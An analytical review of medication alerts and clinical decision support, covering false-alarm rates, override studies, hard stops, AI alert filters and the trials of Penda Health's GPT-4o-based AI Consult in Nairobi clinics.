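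The review gives little support to the idea that alerts must interrupt to work. All four studies of purely passive notices found better prescribing, though none was a randomised trial. Strom, Schinnar and colleagues (2010) compared the two types directly in *Randomized clinical trial of a customized electronic alert requiring an affirmative response*, using alerts about prescribing warfarin with the group of painkillers that includes ibuprofen. For that pair of drugs, the alert that required a response took clinicians' time but made prescribing no safer than an ordinary passive alert did.

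### The arithmetic of false alarms

When a danger is rare, most alerts about it are false, even if the software is accurate. Suppose clinicians place 1,000 orders, of which 20 are dangerous. The software flags 90% of the dangerous orders (its sensitivity) and stays silent for 90% of the safe ones (its specificity). It therefore raises 18 correct alerts and 98 false ones.

| | Dangerous orders | Safe orders | All orders |
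|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 18 | 98 | 116 |
| No alert | 2 | 882 | 884 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Of the 116 alerts, 18 (about 16%) concern a dangerous order. A doctor who places 30 orders a day would see three or four alerts daily, and one for a dangerous order about every second day. A doctor who dismissed every alert unread would be right 84% of the time.

If checking an alert takes a minute, the doctor spends 116 minutes to find 18 dangerous orders, or more than six minutes for each. That is a good use of time if the orders could cause serious bleeding. But the doctor will already know about and have planned for some of these risks, so fewer than 18 alerts provide new information. It is therefore understandable if even a conscientious doctor routinely dismisses the alerts, though doing so lets through all 18 dangerous orders that the software caught.

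Making the software more sensitive would barely help. At 99% sensitivity it would flag about 20 dangerous orders, but the 98 false alarms would remain. Raising specificity to 99% instead would cut the false alarms to about ten, and nearly two in three alerts would then be true. The share of false alarms rises when dangerous orders are rarer. If only five of the 1,000 orders were dangerous, the original software would produce about 100 false alarms and four or five true ones.

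Proportions in practice can be similar to those in the example. *Appropriateness of Alerts and Physicians' Responses* reports alerts on 10.5% of 374,133 medication orders, compared with 11.6% in the example. The researchers checked 382 of the alerts against medical records and judged only 28 (7.3%) clinically relevant. But they had chosen 20 medicines whose alerts physicians often overrode, so the relevant share of all alerts was probably higher.

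### How many overrides are justified

*Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviews 23 studies, in which clinicians overrode between 46.2% and 96.2% of alerts. In many of the studies, pharmacists or physicians then checked the records to judge whether the overrides were appropriate, and their judgments depended heavily on the type of alert. The table gives the ranges found in the individual studies, which in places differ from those in the review's summary.

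| Reason for the alert | Alerts overridden | Overrides judged appropriate |
|---|---|---|
| Allergy to the drug | 46–91% | 83–100% |
| Duplicate of another drug | 29–96% | 82–98% |
| Dose | 82–97% | 44–89% |
| Interaction between drugs | 56–96% | 0–84% |
| Poor kidney function | 74–97% | 12–88% |

Clinicians were usually right to override allergy alerts, often because the patient had taken the drug before without a reaction. Results for interaction and kidney alerts were more mixed. Some of the variation must come from reviewers using different standards, but the contrast also appears within a single outpatient study by Nanji and colleagues, where reviewers accepted 92% of overrides of allergy alerts and only 12% of overrides of interaction or kidney alerts.

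The most common reason clinicians gave for overriding an alert was that they would monitor the patient. That may be a sound plan for someone on warfarin who can return for a blood test within days. The same plan offers little protection in a clinic that has no laboratory or where patients rarely come back. Only five of the studies looked at harm from inappropriate overrides, and all five linked them to more adverse drug events.

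A high override rate is therefore weak evidence of alert fatigue. *Hospital Digital Transformation, Nursing Data Burden, and Leadership and Governance Capacity*, a 2026 review, warns against equating an override with fatigue, inattention or unsafe care. Two clinics could each receive 100 alerts, 15 of them true, and override 90. Clinicians in the first might heed ten true alerts and override the other five, while those in the second might heed ten false alerts and override all 15 true ones. The override rate would be the same, but the second clinic would let through three times as many dangerous orders.

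Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, looked for a better measure in 22 systematic reviews. Only one specified how it measured alert fatigue, and it used the number of alerts. Ray and colleagues reason that clinicians with alert fatigue would override all types of alert at similar rates. In Nanji's study of outpatients, override rates ranged from 24% to 85% depending on the type of alert, so clinicians were still distinguishing between types, even if they misjudged the interaction alerts. The remedy would then be to make the danger clearer, because showing fewer interaction alerts could remove warnings that patients need. Ray and colleagues propose measuring fatigue as a lasting fall in appropriate responses from an earlier baseline, after allowing for other causes, but nobody has yet validated that measure.

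### Workload, complexity and repetition

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for why clinicians stop responding to alerts. One was overload, in which clinicians have more information than they can sort through to find what matters. The other was desensitisation, in which clinicians respond less to an alert as it becomes familiar.

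One study used records from 112 primary care clinicians at a network of safety-net clinics in and around New York City, which serve people who might otherwise go without care. Of the studies of alerts discussed here, its setting is the closest to an overstretched public service. Between January 2010 and June 2013, the clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders, for example about vaccines or diabetes tests, and 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. That is an average of 3.7 messages per visit. The typical clinician accepted 19.4% of reminders. Acceptance of drug alerts was below 1%, so it had almost no room to fall.

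| Clinicians above or below the median for | Reminders accepted, above median | Reminders accepted, below median |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per year | 21.8% | 20.6% |
| Reminders per visit | 15.8% | 26.7% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 17.0% | 25.4% |

After adjustment, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% drop in the likelihood that clinicians would accept a reminder. Each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year was associated with a 10% drop. Clinicians with sicker patients also accepted fewer reminders, but this link narrowly lost statistical significance after adjustment. The number of visits per year made no significant difference.

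This last result does not show that hurried clinicians respond as well as unhurried ones, because yearly visits measure how much a clinician worked for the network, and a part-time doctor with few visits can be rushed throughout every shift. In 2011 the median clinician had 1,695 visits, or about 38 a week over 45 working weeks, which suggests that many worked part-time or had other duties. Ancker and colleagues had no data on time pressure or interruptions. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, a 2026 interview study, hospital staff named time pressure as a cause of fatigue. They also said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's record to do something else, which is when most of the New York reminders appeared.

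A shortage of time could even explain the main finding. Suppose a clinician can act on only one reminder per visit, however many appear. The acceptance rate is 50% with two reminders, 33% with three and 25% with four. The rate falls by a third when the third reminder is added and by a quarter when the fourth is added, similar to the 30% drop in the study, even though the clinician has no fatigue and does the same amount of work at each visit. Removing the least important reminders would still help, because the clinician would more often act on one that matters.

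Low acceptance may also be partly a cause of repeats as well as a result of them, because a reminder about an overdue vaccine can return at the next visit if the clinician ignored it at the last one. Even so, many repeats seem to have been wasted. When clinicians had overridden the first instance of a reminder, they also overrode later instances 87.9% of the time. For drug alerts the figure was 99.9%. Repeats made up about a quarter of a typical clinician's reminders and nearly a third of the drug alerts. Software that stopped repeating an alert after a considered override could therefore remove many interruptions at little risk, provided the alert returned when the patient's condition or dose changed.

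Ancker and colleagues found no clear sign of desensitisation. Of six newly introduced reminders, only the one for flu vaccination had an early peak in acceptance followed by a fall, and patients who came later in the season may already have had the vaccine elsewhere. An earlier study they cite found that responses to alerts about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. The New York clinicians in Ancker's study were already receiving thousands of messages a year, so they may have stopped paying attention long before the new reminders were introduced.

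Nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training, were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept drug alerts, though the absolute difference was small (0.9% of alerts accepted versus 0.2%). Ancker and colleagues suggest that this is because nurse practitioners follow guidelines more closely or have had less training in pharmacology.

### Orders that cannot go ahead

Strom and his team at the University of Pennsylvania tested a much stronger alert in another randomised trial, also published in 2010. It concerned warfarin and trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, an antibiotic that makes bleeding more likely in people who take warfarin. According to Penn Medicine, the university's health system, Strom called their interaction "one of the very, very few drug interactions that have been shown to matter".

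When a clinician tried to order both drugs, the software blocked the order unless the clinician certified that the patient needed the combination. The team deliberately made certification inconvenient and called the design a "nearly hard stop". For clinicians in the control group, the order prompted a call from a pharmacist, which was the hospitals' existing safeguard. Nearly 2,000 clinicians took part, and their orders generated 342 alerts.

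The team counted a response as successful if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes. This happened after 57.2% of alerts in the nearly hard-stop group and 13.5% in the control group. The contrast with the team's other trial suggests that the difficulty of overriding an alert matters more than whether it requires a response, though the two trials involved different drugs.

After six months, the university's ethics board stopped the trial because four patients in the nearly hard-stop group had gone without a drug they needed. Two had waited for the antibiotic and two for warfarin. International Business Times' *Automatic drug safety system can delay treatment* reports a longest delay of three days. None of the four was harmed, according to Penn Medicine. The board had at first rejected the trial because it thought the new alert was so obviously better that using the old safeguard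 would be unethical.

The nearly hard stop appeared 194 times, and clinicians responded as intended in 111 cases. At the control group's rate they would have done so in about 26, so the stronger alert led to about 85 extra changes in orders, along with four known delays. Whether the changes justify the delays depends on how many of the 85 patients would otherwise have bled, which cannot be determined from changes in orders. The trial counted a response as intended if the clinician did not reorder the drug within ten minutes, so it would have counted at least some harmful delays, in which a clinician gave up on a drug the patient needed, as intended responses.

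A larger body of evidence on hard stops is broadly favourable. TechTarget's *Hard Stops in EHRs, Clinical Decision Support Can Improve Care* describes a review of 32 studies by Powers and colleagues. Eleven of the 15 studies that evaluated care delivery found an improvement, as did half of those that examined patients' health. Hard stops did better than soft stops in three of the four studies that compared them. None of the four compared how often each type led to adverse events, although the Pennsylvania trial had shown that a blocked order can delay treatment a patient needs.

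Staff also found ways around the blocks. Of the ten studies in the review that reported on users' experience, three found that clinicians accepted the hard stops poorly. In one, clinicians had to record the purpose of chemotherapy before they could complete a note, but they avoided the template and recording did not improve. In another, researchers suspected that staff were entering false data to stay below the threshold that triggered the block. In the third, clinicians took the quickest route through a compulsory pain assessment, even when it produced contradictory notes.

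Workarounds can leave a patient less safe than if there had been no alert. A doctor who could not prescribe ibuprofen with warfarin might remove the warfarin from the patient's list to get the order through. The patient would then be taking both drugs, and the software could no longer warn the next doctor. In a clinic that still uses paper, the doctor might write the prescription by hand.

Studies with better acceptance credited involving users closely and making changes quickly when they complained, and one suggested that its hard stops were tolerable because they were rare. *A hard look at hard stops and workarounds* (2023), from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices in the US, also recommends that physicians and pharmacists help decide where to use hard stops. A hard stop also needs someone to grant exceptions. In Pennsylvania a pharmacist could call about each risky order, but a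 rural clinic with one clinical officer may have nobody to ask. A hard stop there would either allow no exceptions or let the clinical officer approve their own, which would make it a soft stop.

### When clinicians use decision support

Much decision support does not block anything, so clinicians can ignore it. Across the trials that Kouri and colleagues pooled, clinicians used it in about a third of eligible cases, but the figure depended on how researchers counted. Uptake was 26.1% by event, such as the share of alerts answered, and 32.9% by patient. It was 65.6% by clinician, so about a third of clinicians never tried the tool during the trial.

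Kouri and colleagues then examined 52 features of the tools and of how organisations introduced them, using meta-regression to test whether results differed between studies with and without each feature. Two features predicted higher uptake. One was a formal check, before launch, that the patient data the tool needed were available and of good quality. The other was an effort to remove other obstacles to the recommended care, such as the cost of a medicine.

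If clinicians used a tool in 30% of eligible cases, the model's estimates put uptake at about 59% with the data check, or about 69% with the effort to remove obstacles. But these estimates are very uncertain. Only seven of the 58 tools in the analysis came with an effort to remove obstacles, and organisations that take these precautions probably introduce tools more carefully in other ways too. Kouri and colleagues describe the analysis as exploratory.

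Both findings make practical sense, because a tool that works from an outdated drug list gives bad advice or prompts the doctor to type in what is missing, and advice to prescribe a drug is useless if the pharmacy has run out. No feature of a tool's content or design clearly predicted uptake, including a requirement to give a reason for an override. However, only seven tools had that requirement, which is too few to rule out an effect in either direction.

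### Using AI to filter alerts

AI could reduce false alarms by using more of the patient's record, such as whether the patient has tolerated a drug before. Some AI systems generate their own alerts, while others filter alerts from an existing system.

MedGuard is a machine-learning system that flags prescriptions that do not match the patient's recorded diagnoses. In *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts*, a 2025 study, it produced alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and clinicians accepted 56.55% of those alerts, a far higher rate than for most rule-based systems. However, the study had no comparison group, and clinicians could accept an alert by adding a missing diagnosis to the record instead of changing the drug. Those additions improve the data, but many probably prevented no harm.

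Another system, MedAware, learns normal prescribing patterns and flags unusual orders. *Partnerships to advance patient safety and address preventable harm*, a 2026 collection of case studies, reports that MedAware generated nearly 100 times fewer alerts than the rule-based system at Sheba Medical Center in Israel. MedAware's alerts were five times more clinically relevant and caused over eight times as many prescribing changes.

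These figures are ambiguous because a rate per alert can rise while the total falls. Suppose the old system produced 10,000 alerts, of which 10% were relevant, and the new one produces 100, of which 50% are relevant. The share of relevant alerts has risen fivefold, but their number has dropped from 1,000 to 50. If the eightfold increase in prescribing changes is also a rate per alert, the total number of changes in this example fell by about 92%. If it is a total, changes rose eightfold despite 99% fewer alerts, which would be a remarkable result.

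MedAware may be more useful as an addition to older alerts than as a replacement. At two academic medical centres in Boston, 68.2% of its 10,668 alerts concerned problems that the existing system would not have flagged. Reviewers judged 79.7% of a random sample clinically valid. Adding the new alerts could therefore catch more of the dangerous orders, but it would interrupt clinicians more often unless the hospitals removed some old alerts.

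Less evidence supports filters that hide existing alerts. *The use of artificial intelligence to optimize medication alerts* (Graafsma, Murphy and colleagues, 2024) reviewed early work on such methods. According to *Beyond Human Error*, a 2026 review of medication safety in intensive care, it found that models trained on clinicians' past responses could accurately predict which alerts were of low value. But most of the evidence comes from simulations, and *Beyond Human Error* calls for trials to establish that filtered alerts are as safe as unfiltered ones. *Computational Approaches to Penicillin Allergy De-labelling* (2026) describes HELIOT, a prototype that combines notes on past reactions with drug data. It outperformed rule-based allergy alerts, but only on invented patients.

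If clinicians wrongly overrode most interaction alerts, as reviewers judged in Nanji's study, a filter trained on their past responses could hide the warnings they most needed to heed. Training the filter on expert judgments of each alert would avoid this, but experts would first have to review thousands of records.

A filter that hides some true alerts can still prevent more harm than it causes. In the example of 1,000 orders, suppose the filter hides 80% of the 98 false alarms and 10% of the 18 true alerts. About 20 false and 16 true alerts remain, so almost half are true. If clinicians acted on 30% of true alerts before, they caught about five dangerous orders. With the filter, they would catch as many by acting on a third of the remaining true alerts, and eight by acting on half.

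Clinicians may not respond that well. Ancker and colleagues cite a hospital that retired irrelevant alerts, after which pharmacists' override rate fell only from 93% to 86%. The same uncertainty applies to LLM tools that rank their own warnings by urgency, such as AI Consult in Kenya, which uses red alerts. Before hiding any alerts, a hospital could measure part of the risk by running the filter in the background and having pharmacists review the alerts it would have removed, while every alert stays on the screen.

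## An AI safety check in busy Nairobi clinics

AI Consult, the LLM tool at Penda Health in Kenya, gives clinicians written advice about the patient and interrupts them with warnings. In a 2025 study, clinicians who had the tool made fewer errors, but they left many of its most serious warnings unresolved until managers coached them and compared them with their colleagues. A later randomised trial found better notes and treatment plans but no clear benefit to patients.

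Penda, a private company, runs 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, most of them in low- and middle-income districts. It records more than 1,000 visits a day and employs more than 100 clinical officers, according to *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025). Vyonne Njeri, one of those officers, says in NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* that her team may see five or six patients an hour. If each officer works at that rate, a patient gets 10 to 12 minutes.

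### The version clinicians had to request

Penda introduced the first version of the tool in February 2024. Clinicians who wanted advice clicked a button in the patient's electronic record and chose a long commentary on the case, a summary of up to one paragraph, or a treatment plan. From September, they could also choose comments on the notes.

Published figures for its uptake differ. Obong’o, Njenga and colleagues (2026), in *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns*, report that use rose from 4% to 47% of visits between February and October 2024. Over the whole period, clinicians used it in 56,050 of 258,106 visits, or 21.7%. Korom and colleagues, writing in July 2025, say that the same version reached about 60% of visits, but they don't say when. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system*,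 found that clinicians used it in 46.8% of 78,366 consultations between July and September 2024. By September, seven of the 16 clinics had passed 60%.

Different denominators could explain much of the gap. Clinicians used the tool 20,085 times in September 2024, which is about 14,900 visits at the average of 1.35 uses per visit. That would be 46% of an average month's visits as counted by Obong’o and colleagues, who apparently included dental, laboratory and pharmacy visits. It would be 57% of an average month's consultations in the safety review. The 60% figure is therefore plausible for the end of the period, but not for the eight months as a whole.

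Interviews with Penda staff suggest why many visits went without advice. Some clinicians requested it only for complex or unclear cases and skipped it when they felt sure. Any tool that gives advice only on request has this weakness, because a clinician who is confidently wrong has no reason to ask. Clinicians also preferred advice they could read quickly. They chose the summary, which Penda had added after complaints about length, in 61% of uses and the long commentary in 15%. They rarely asked for criticism of their notes.

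Staff disagreed about how the tool affected their time. Nine said it could lengthen a consultation because they had to enter more detail and wait for the answer, while 13 said it saved them from looking for a colleague to ask. When the internet connection failed, the advice arrived late.

### Harmful and helpful advice

In the safety review, physicians also examined how clinicians responded to the advice, reading 1,469 records from consultations in which the clinician had requested the long commentary. They judged that 115 of the responses (7.8%) contained a potentially harmful recommendation, and that clinicians had followed 67 of these (58%) at least in part. Clinicians acted on only 22% of the helpful advice that could have reduced a risk in their original plan. In 62% of the consultations, they changed nothing in response to the tool.

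Part of the contrast in these figures, which seem to show strong automation bias, may come from the effort involved. Researchers re-examined the 37 cases that reviewers had called major safety concerns and found that many were matters of judgement. In most, the LLM had failed to object to something, for example by endorsing a wrong treatment the clinician had already entered. A clinician can "follow" such advice by leaving the plan as it is, whereas following helpful advice usually means changing it. The review also had no comparison group, so it can't show how many of the 67 plans would have been just as harmful without the tool.

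Penda's own quality team had earlier audited 100 responses and rated none of them harmful. The later review rated about 8% harmful, so the two teams probably applied different standards.

### Moving the check into the background

In January 2025 Penda replaced the button with a version that checked every visit automatically. Whenever a clinician filled in an important field, such as the diagnosis or the medicines, and moved on, the software sent the record so far to GPT-4o. The LLM returned a colour, a reason for it and a suggested action.

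- Green meant no concerns, and a tick appeared.
- Yellow meant moderate concerns. A bell appeared, and the clinician could open the advice or ignore it.
- Red meant a safety-critical problem. A box appeared, and the clinician had to view and acknowledge it before continuing.

Red was therefore an interruptive alert but not a hard stop. The optional yellow signal could also matter. Njeri told NPR about a four-month-old boy with a fever and a stuffy nose, whom she would have diagnosed with a cold and sent home. A yellow message flagged his fast heart rate, and when she listened to his chest she heard a murmur. A specialist later confirmed a heart defect.

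Clinicians' acceptance depended heavily on when the check ran. Penda first tried running it when the clinician sent the patient to the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan to the patient and found it awkward to take back. Checking after each field gave clinicians the advice while they could still easily change the plan. This supports the idea that clinicians dismiss a warning more readily once they have told the patient the plan.

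Checking earlier created a different problem because the software could evaluate unfinished notes. In testing, a red alert about an earlier stage sometimes appeared while a clinician was still typing. Acknowledging the alert took the clinician out of the text field, which triggered a check of the unfinished text. That check could produce another red alert, and acknowledging it triggered another check. Penda ended the loop by changing the software so that acknowledging an alert no longer triggered a check.

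Penda also had to adjust the thresholds for each colour repeatedly. It continued to use red alerts for missing vital signs, since a clinician can't safely interpret many symptoms without them. Early versions also gave red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. These gaps were reasonable to point out, but filling them would have required much longer notes than clinicians normally wrote, so Penda made this threshold more lenient to avoid alert fatigue. It also stopped the tool from asking for tests that its clinics did not offer, or for blood pressure readings that they did not routinely take from children.

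Without the green tick, clinicians couldn't tell whether the software had found nothing or was still running, so they waited in case a warning was coming. The designers had not foreseen this problem. The tick let clinicians move on, although some could have taken it as proof that the plan was safe.

Speed mattered for the same reason. Responses slowed sharply when many clinicians used the tool at once, which Penda discovered only by watching them work. Its engineers then brought the average response time below three seconds. Penda considered speed more important than the better answers that slower reasoning models could give on difficult questions.

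One obstacle was that some clinicians wrote their notes after the visit, so the patient might already have collected the medicine when the warning appeared. Penda coached them to write notes during the visit, which was a major change for some and may have taken more effort than dealing with the alert.

### The 2025 study

Korom and colleagues studied the new version between 30 January and 18 April 2025. Penda gave it to a randomly chosen half of the clinicians in each of 15 clinics. For the other half, the software ran the same checks and recorded the colours but displayed nothing, so the researchers could see which warnings those clinicians would have received.

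The published total is 39,849 visits, but the 20,589 visits with the tool and 18,990 without it add up to 39,579. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) gives 20,859 visits with the tool, which suggests that someone swapped two digits. The difference is too small to affect the results.

Penda tracked the share of visits that clinicians "left in red", meaning the last check on at least one part of the visit was red. At first, this share was 35–40% in both groups, so displaying the alerts made very little difference. OpenAI says clinicians often ignored red alerts because they did not yet know how important the alerts were. Some clinicians may never have seen them, because the alerts did not appear reliably early in the rollout.

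An infant with vomiting, fever and low oxygen levels died after a visit during this first month. The tool had produced several red alerts recommending oxygen and rechecking the child's breathing, but Penda could not tell whether the clinician had seen them. In the group without the tool, a young adult with chest pain died after a visit in which the hidden checks had also turned red. Penda's reviewers, who knew how each case had ended, thought that following the alerts might have prevented both deaths.

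### Coaching and comparison with colleagues

In March 2025 Penda began what it called active deployment. Respected colleagues at each clinic explained how they used the tool and gave weekly coaching. Training sessions presented real cases in which a clinician had acted on a red alert and improved a patient's care. Managers also told each clinician what share of visits they had left in red and which decile that put them in among their colleagues. Many were surprised by their ranking. Penda publicly recognised those who did well.

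The share of visits left in red then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool, while it stayed at about 40% among the others. Coaching probably contributed, but Penda also made the alerts faster and more reliable around the same time, and clinicians had more practice by then. Clinicians weren't randomly assigned to receive coaching, so the study can't separate these causes.

Clinicians still left many red alerts unresolved. At the end of the study, about 35% of visits with the tool had a red alert on the first check of at least one part of the visit, and about 20% ended with one. If most of the visits that ended with a red alert also started with one, clinicians failed to clear the alert in more than half of the visits that started with one. Clearing an alert also doesn't always mean better care, because a clinician can sometimes do it by adding a sentence to the notes.

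Coaching did not work for every clinician. Among those who resolved alerts most consistently, at the 10th percentile, the share of visits left in red fell from 20% to zero. At the 90th percentile, where clinicians left the most visits in red, the share rose again towards the end. Korom and colleagues suggest that these clinicians may have been generally disengaged. An average can hide such a group, whose patients get little protection from the tool.

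Some clinicians may also have learned to avoid mistakes before the tool pointed them out. The share of visits in which a first check was red fell from 45% to 35% in the group with the tool but stayed at 45–50% in the other group. For treatment decisions alone, the fall was 10 to 15 percentage points. Clinicians may have become better at choosing treatments, or better at writing notes that GPT-4o accepted. Researchers could test for learning by removing the tool for some clinicians and checking whether their decisions stayed better.

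### Errors, notes and opinions

To measure errors, 108 physicians rated notes from a random sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which clinicians had the tool. In the main period, after coaching began, diagnostic errors were 16% lower with the tool (95% confidence interval 7% to 24%) and treatment errors were 13% lower (7% to 18%). During the first month, the reductions were 6% and 4%, and both could have been due to chance.

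These are relative reductions from a high starting point. The published figures imply that diagnostic errors fell from about 35% of visits to 29%, and treatment errors from about 57% to 50%. Penda's clinicians may have been less careless than these rates suggest, because pairs of physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error. This disagreement affects both groups alike, so it is more likely to obscure a difference between them than to create one.

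Errors were common even when the tool showed a green tick. The physician raters found a diagnostic error in 20.5% of visits where the last diagnosis check was green, and a treatment error in 33.6% of visits where the last treatment check was green. The colours were still informative, because the error rates were higher when the last check was red, at 46.2% for diagnosis and 68.1% for treatment. But a hurried clinician who treated green as clearance would miss many errors. The study did not test whether clinicians checked less after seeing the tick.

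The physicians judged care from the notes alone, which complicates the comparison because the tool also made the notes longer. By the end of the study, the median note was 600 characters with the tool and 490 without it. A physician reading a fuller note may see fewer errors even if the patient received the same care. The reduction in treatment errors was larger with two LLMs as raters (19% and 22%) than with the physicians. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that this may be because clinicians had already revised their notes in response to an LLM. However, the physicians also found that clinicians with the tool prescribed wrong medicines less often, which longer notes are less likely to explain.

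In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) relied less on notes. Health workers at two outpatient clinics in Nigeria drafted a plan for each patient and could revise it after feedback from an LLM. The researchers evaluated the plans using laboratory tests and the help of physicians at the clinics.

Penda's clinicians rated the tool highly in an anonymous survey. All respondents in the group with the tool said it improved their care, and 75% called the improvement substantial, though more were somewhat satisfied (58%) than very satisfied (42%). Only 36 of the 57 clinicians in that group (63%) responded, and 23 of 49 (47%) did in the other group. Clinicians who ignored the alerts may well have been less likely to answer the survey.

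One clinician complained that the tool took a lot of time because it required detailed notes. Another received red alerts for prescribing injections even after recording that the patient was vomiting and could not keep tablets down. That clinician had good reason to leave the visit in red, but doing so would have counted against them in the comparison with colleagues.

OpenAI, which sells access to GPT-4o, paid for the study. Its staff co-authored the paper, helped with the analysis and selected the physicians who rated the notes. Other authors worked for Penda. Random assignment and blinded ratings limit how much these interests could have influenced the results, but a team with less at stake needed to test the findings.

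### The randomised trial

PATH, a global health non-profit, sponsored such a trial with money from the Gates Foundation. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for the tool but had no part in designing, analysing or reporting the trial. Two authors held stock options in Penda.

Agweyu and colleagues enrolled 9,691 patients at Penda's 16 clinics between April and July 2025. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, 52 to use AI Consult and 51 to work without it. The trial was cluster-randomised, with each officer's patients forming a cluster. The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, which included a return visit with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to emergency or higher-level care, a missed diagnosis and death.

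Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without it. After adjustment for the clinic and the officer, however, the odds of failure were 23% lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). The interval includes 1, so the result is also consistent with the tool having no effect.

The reversal probably happened because the two groups' patients were distributed differently across the clinics. Zimmerman, the clinic with the most patients in the trial, supplied 23% of the patients in the group with the tool and only 8.6% of those in the other group. Pipeline supplied 1.9% and 13%, respectively. If treatment fails more often at some clinics, the group with a larger share of its patients there will look worse, regardless of the tool's effect. An invented example with two clinics shows how this can happen.

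| | Failures with the tool | Failures without the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 24 of 800 (3.0%) | 8 of 200 (4.0%) |
| Clinic B | 1 of 200 (0.5%) | 8 of 800 (1.0%) |
| Both clinics | 25 of 1,000 (2.5%) | 16 of 1,000 (1.6%) |

The tool does better at each clinic but worse overall because most of its patients came to the clinic where treatment fails more often. Adjustment corrects for this by comparing like with like, so the adjusted figure is the better guide. It is still uncertain because the trial averaged only about three officers per group at each clinic. Agweyu and colleagues report that the estimates favoured the tool at 14 of the 16 clinics, but their model pulls each clinic's estimate towards the overall average, so the 14 estimates aren't independent evidence.

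The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit. The researchers had planned it on the assumption that the tool would halve treatment failure, from 2% to 1%. The results are compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more. Bilal Mateen, a co-author, told NPR that a trial would need about 139,000 people to detect a meaningful difference. Alastair Denniston, another co-author, adds in the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* that many primary care patients have conditions that clear up without treatment, so better decisions may change few outcomes.

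The trial may also have underestimated the tool's effect because it began four days after the 2025 study ended. Unless Penda kept the same groups, some officers in the trial's control group had used the tool until a few days earlier and may have kept applying what they had learned.

Clinical decisions did seem to improve, as in the 2025 study. Six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 2,000 consultations. With the tool, the odds that they considered the recorded diagnosis appropriate were 74% higher, and the odds for the treatment plan were 71% higher. But officers with the tool were no better at choosing when to give antibiotics to patients with a fever, or at diagnosing and treating high blood pressure. Some of these comparisons involved few patients, so they could have missed a real improvement.

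### Good warnings that clinicians did not fully follow

The same physicians reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts. They rated 91.8% as definitely or mostly safe and appropriate, 4.0% as neutral, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%.

The physicians considered the officer's response to the advice justified in only 28.4% of cases. Officers partly or completely refused the advice in 805 cases, and the physicians must have considered at least 521 of these refusals (65%) unjustified, even if they disapproved of every officer who followed the advice in full. This differs from drug allergy alerts, where reviewers usually side with the clinician who overrides the alert. False alarms therefore can't explain most of the resistance to AI Consult's red alerts.

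The reviewers read the notes but did not see the patient, which limits their judgment, since they could not know what an officer had noticed but not typed. "Partly followed" could also describe an officer who took the most important of several suggestions and left the rest for lack of time.

The researchers in the trial added no incentives to follow the tool's advice, so officers used it without the extra pressure of the 2025 study, though Penda's usual audits and feedback continued. The trial is therefore closer to what a clinic could expect from installing the software, while the 2025 study shows what the software and an energetic management campaign achieved together. Comparing their figures can't show how much the campaign added, because the two studies measured responses differently.

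### Two findings on time

In the 2025 study, clinicians with the tool spent a median of 16.43 minutes attending to each patient, about 3.4 minutes (26%) longer than the 13.01 minutes for those without it. In the trial, the median consultation was 11 minutes in both groups. A statistical test did find that consultations in the trial were slightly longer with the tool, but by an estimated one minute at most, and 95% of the patients surveyed said the length was about right.

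Part of the disagreement may come from measurement. Even without the tool, visits took 13 minutes in one study and 11 in the other, though both studies took place in the same network within a few months. The researchers may have used different start and end points to time visits. The trial also excluded patients who needed emergency care, and their visits might have taken longer. Neither comparison of medians adjusted for the fact that clinics made up different shares of each group. Officers may also have become faster with practice.

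Coaching is another possible cause. In the 2025 study, visit lengths were similar in the two groups when the software ran few checks, but the gap widened with more checks. This suggests that clinicians spent the extra time responding to alerts. They also wrote longer notes. An officer who acknowledges an alert and moves on spends only a few seconds on it. If the trial's officers did this more often because nobody was pressing them to clear red alerts, their consultations would have been shorter, but some of the benefit would have been lost. Managers should therefore not assume that a clinic can achieve the 2025 study's error reduction with as little added time as in the trial.

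### Public clinics and newer models

Penda's experience shows that clinicians with about 11 minutes per patient can work with an AI check that runs on every visit, but it can't show whether clinicians with five minutes would do the same. Penda also had advantages that many public clinics lack. It has used electronic records since 2017, and its clinics have laboratories and pharmacies on site, so clinicians could often act on the advice at once. It also had staff who could monitor thousands of automated checks a day, coach individual clinicians and change the software within weeks.

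The benefit could be smaller or larger in public clinics. A clinic that keeps paper records would have to replace them before it could use such a tool. Kamau, Mbugua and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Feasibility, acceptance, and workflow integration of an AI-enabled clinical decision support system* that the main barrier to a different AI tool in Kiambu County, Kenya, was its poor fit with daily work, not reluctance to use AI. But Penda already had regular audits, and an earlier rule-based system had helped raise adherence to guidelines from 40% to over 90%. Clinics that start from a lower standard have more errors to prevent, so they could benefit more if staff have the time, tests and medicines to act on a warning.

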